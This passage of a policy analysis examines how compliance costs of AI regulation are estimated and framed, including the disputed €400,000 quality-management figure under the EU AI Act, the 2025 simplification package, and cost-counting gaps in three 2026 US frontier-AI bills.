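The €400,000 figure is more defensible, but it doesn't describe a typical company. CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The center probably added the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance, which gives about €401,000. A company pays this in full only if it starts with no such system, and compliance costs less for its later products. The requirement also applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so a company that only deploys a system it bought doesn't have to meet it.

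The Commission official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 was a maximum from the medical devices sector, for a company with 100 employees that had to start from scratch, and called this a "truly exceptional case". But such a company would also have to keep paying for maintenance. Over five years it could spend €330,000 + 5 × €71,400 = €687,000, so €400,000 may even be too low for the worst-placed company.

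Suppose 100 small companies each sell one high-risk system. Ninety-five already have a quality management system and pay €12,000 each, while the other five have none and pay €400,000 each.

| What the headline describes | Cost |
|---|---|
| The typical (median) company | €12,000 |
| The average company | €31,400 |
| The worst-placed company | €400,000 |
| All 100 companies | €3.14 million |

Each of these rows could support a true headline. The total looks largest but is a poor guide to whether a company can afford the rule, since it would double if there were twice as many companies. The median leaves out the five companies that bear 64% of the cost. If those five are mostly start-ups, the rule could keep new competitors out of the market while costing established companies very little.

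Mueller made that argument to Tech Monitor, and suggested that the Commission reimburse companies for quality management if it believed they wouldn't have to pay for it. This would turn the hypothetical compensation in the Kaldor–Hicks criterion into a real payment, and it would cost little if the Commission was right about how few companies needed it. The Commission agreed that new companies needed support and pointed to a separate plan to help them invest and comply.

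The Commission and Mueller also disagreed about the baseline. The Commission argued that companies already had to make their systems accurate and robust in order to sell them, so this work wasn't a cost of the law. Mueller asked why, in that case, the law was necessary. The Commission replied that it couldn't leave people's rights and safety to companies' good will. Both arguments have some merit. If 90% of companies already do the required checks, the law adds costs only for the remaining 10%, but most of its benefits come from that 10% too. An agency can't fairly exclude existing good practice from the law's costs while counting all the benefits of that practice.

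#### The simplification package

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules by up to 16 months. It also proposed letting small and mid-sized companies use a simpler form of quality management, which the Act had allowed only for the very smallest. This would help the companies to which the €400,000 figure applies. A document from the Council of the EU also lists wider use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under supervision, and more centralized oversight by the EU's AI Office. Another change would let companies process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias.

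The Commission mostly justified the package with totals. It estimated that giving somewhat larger companies the same simpler paperwork and other concessions as small companies would save at least €225 million a year. It also estimated that its whole package of digital reforms, which also covered data and privacy law, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Neither figure shows how much a start-up without a quality management system would save.

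*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, also has the €31 billion figure in its headline. This is the same amount as Mueller's estimate, which covered the years up to 2025. The high-risk rules were not due to apply until August 2026, so companies can't have paid most of that sum in that period.

Bonefeld-Dahl wrote on behalf of companies that make machines and medical devices and already struggle with the cost of existing rules. Such companies usually have quality management systems, so the €400,000 doesn't apply to them either. Their complaint is more about having to meet two similar sets of rules at once. To measure the extra cost, an agency would have to compare their costs under both sets with their costs under the older rules alone.

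### The US proposals of late 2026

Members of the US Congress have made three proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

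Hashim and colleagues mention no rule in any of them for counting the costs to developers or users. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces the SAFE AI Act and describes its safety requirements, penalties and emergency powers, but it contains no such rule either.

Under the original FRONTIER Act, from July, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). Independent organizations would assess models against this benchmark. The definition doesn't specify whose benefits count or how to add them up.

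It is also a test of the whole model, which makes it a poor guide to how strict a safeguard should be. Suppose an assessor can put a model's benefits and its expected catastrophic harm in the same units:

| Safeguard | Benefits | Expected harm | Benefits minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Narrow filter | 99 | 10 | 89 |
| Broad filter | 60 | 9 | 51 |

All three versions pass because the benefits exceed the harm in every row, but the narrow filter is clearly the best choice. Compared with having no filter, it prevents 50 units of harm for a loss of 1, while widening it would prevent only 1 more unit for a further loss of 39. To choose between the versions, a regulator has to compare each safeguard with the alternatives.

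The July bill partly accounted for developers' costs by setting their duties according to their size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. This protects small developers without anyone having to calculate their costs, but it doesn't protect small groups of users, because a virologist who uses a large company's model gets whatever safeguards apply to that company.

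If Congress passes one of these proposals without a rule for counting costs, existing law will partly determine how they are counted. The Commerce Department would normally have to assess major new regulations under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, so it would add up the costs without weights and describe their distribution separately. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 also requires agencies to analyze a rule's effects on small businesses and other small organizations. An agency could skip that analysis if the rule would not significantly affect a "substantial number" of them, even if it would ruin a few.

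Circular A-4 covers regulations that apply generally, not orders to block a single model. Such orders can still impose large losses on users, as happened when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. Many of the most important decisions under the MONITOR Act would concern single models, so a regulator could refuse or delay a release without estimating what users would lose.
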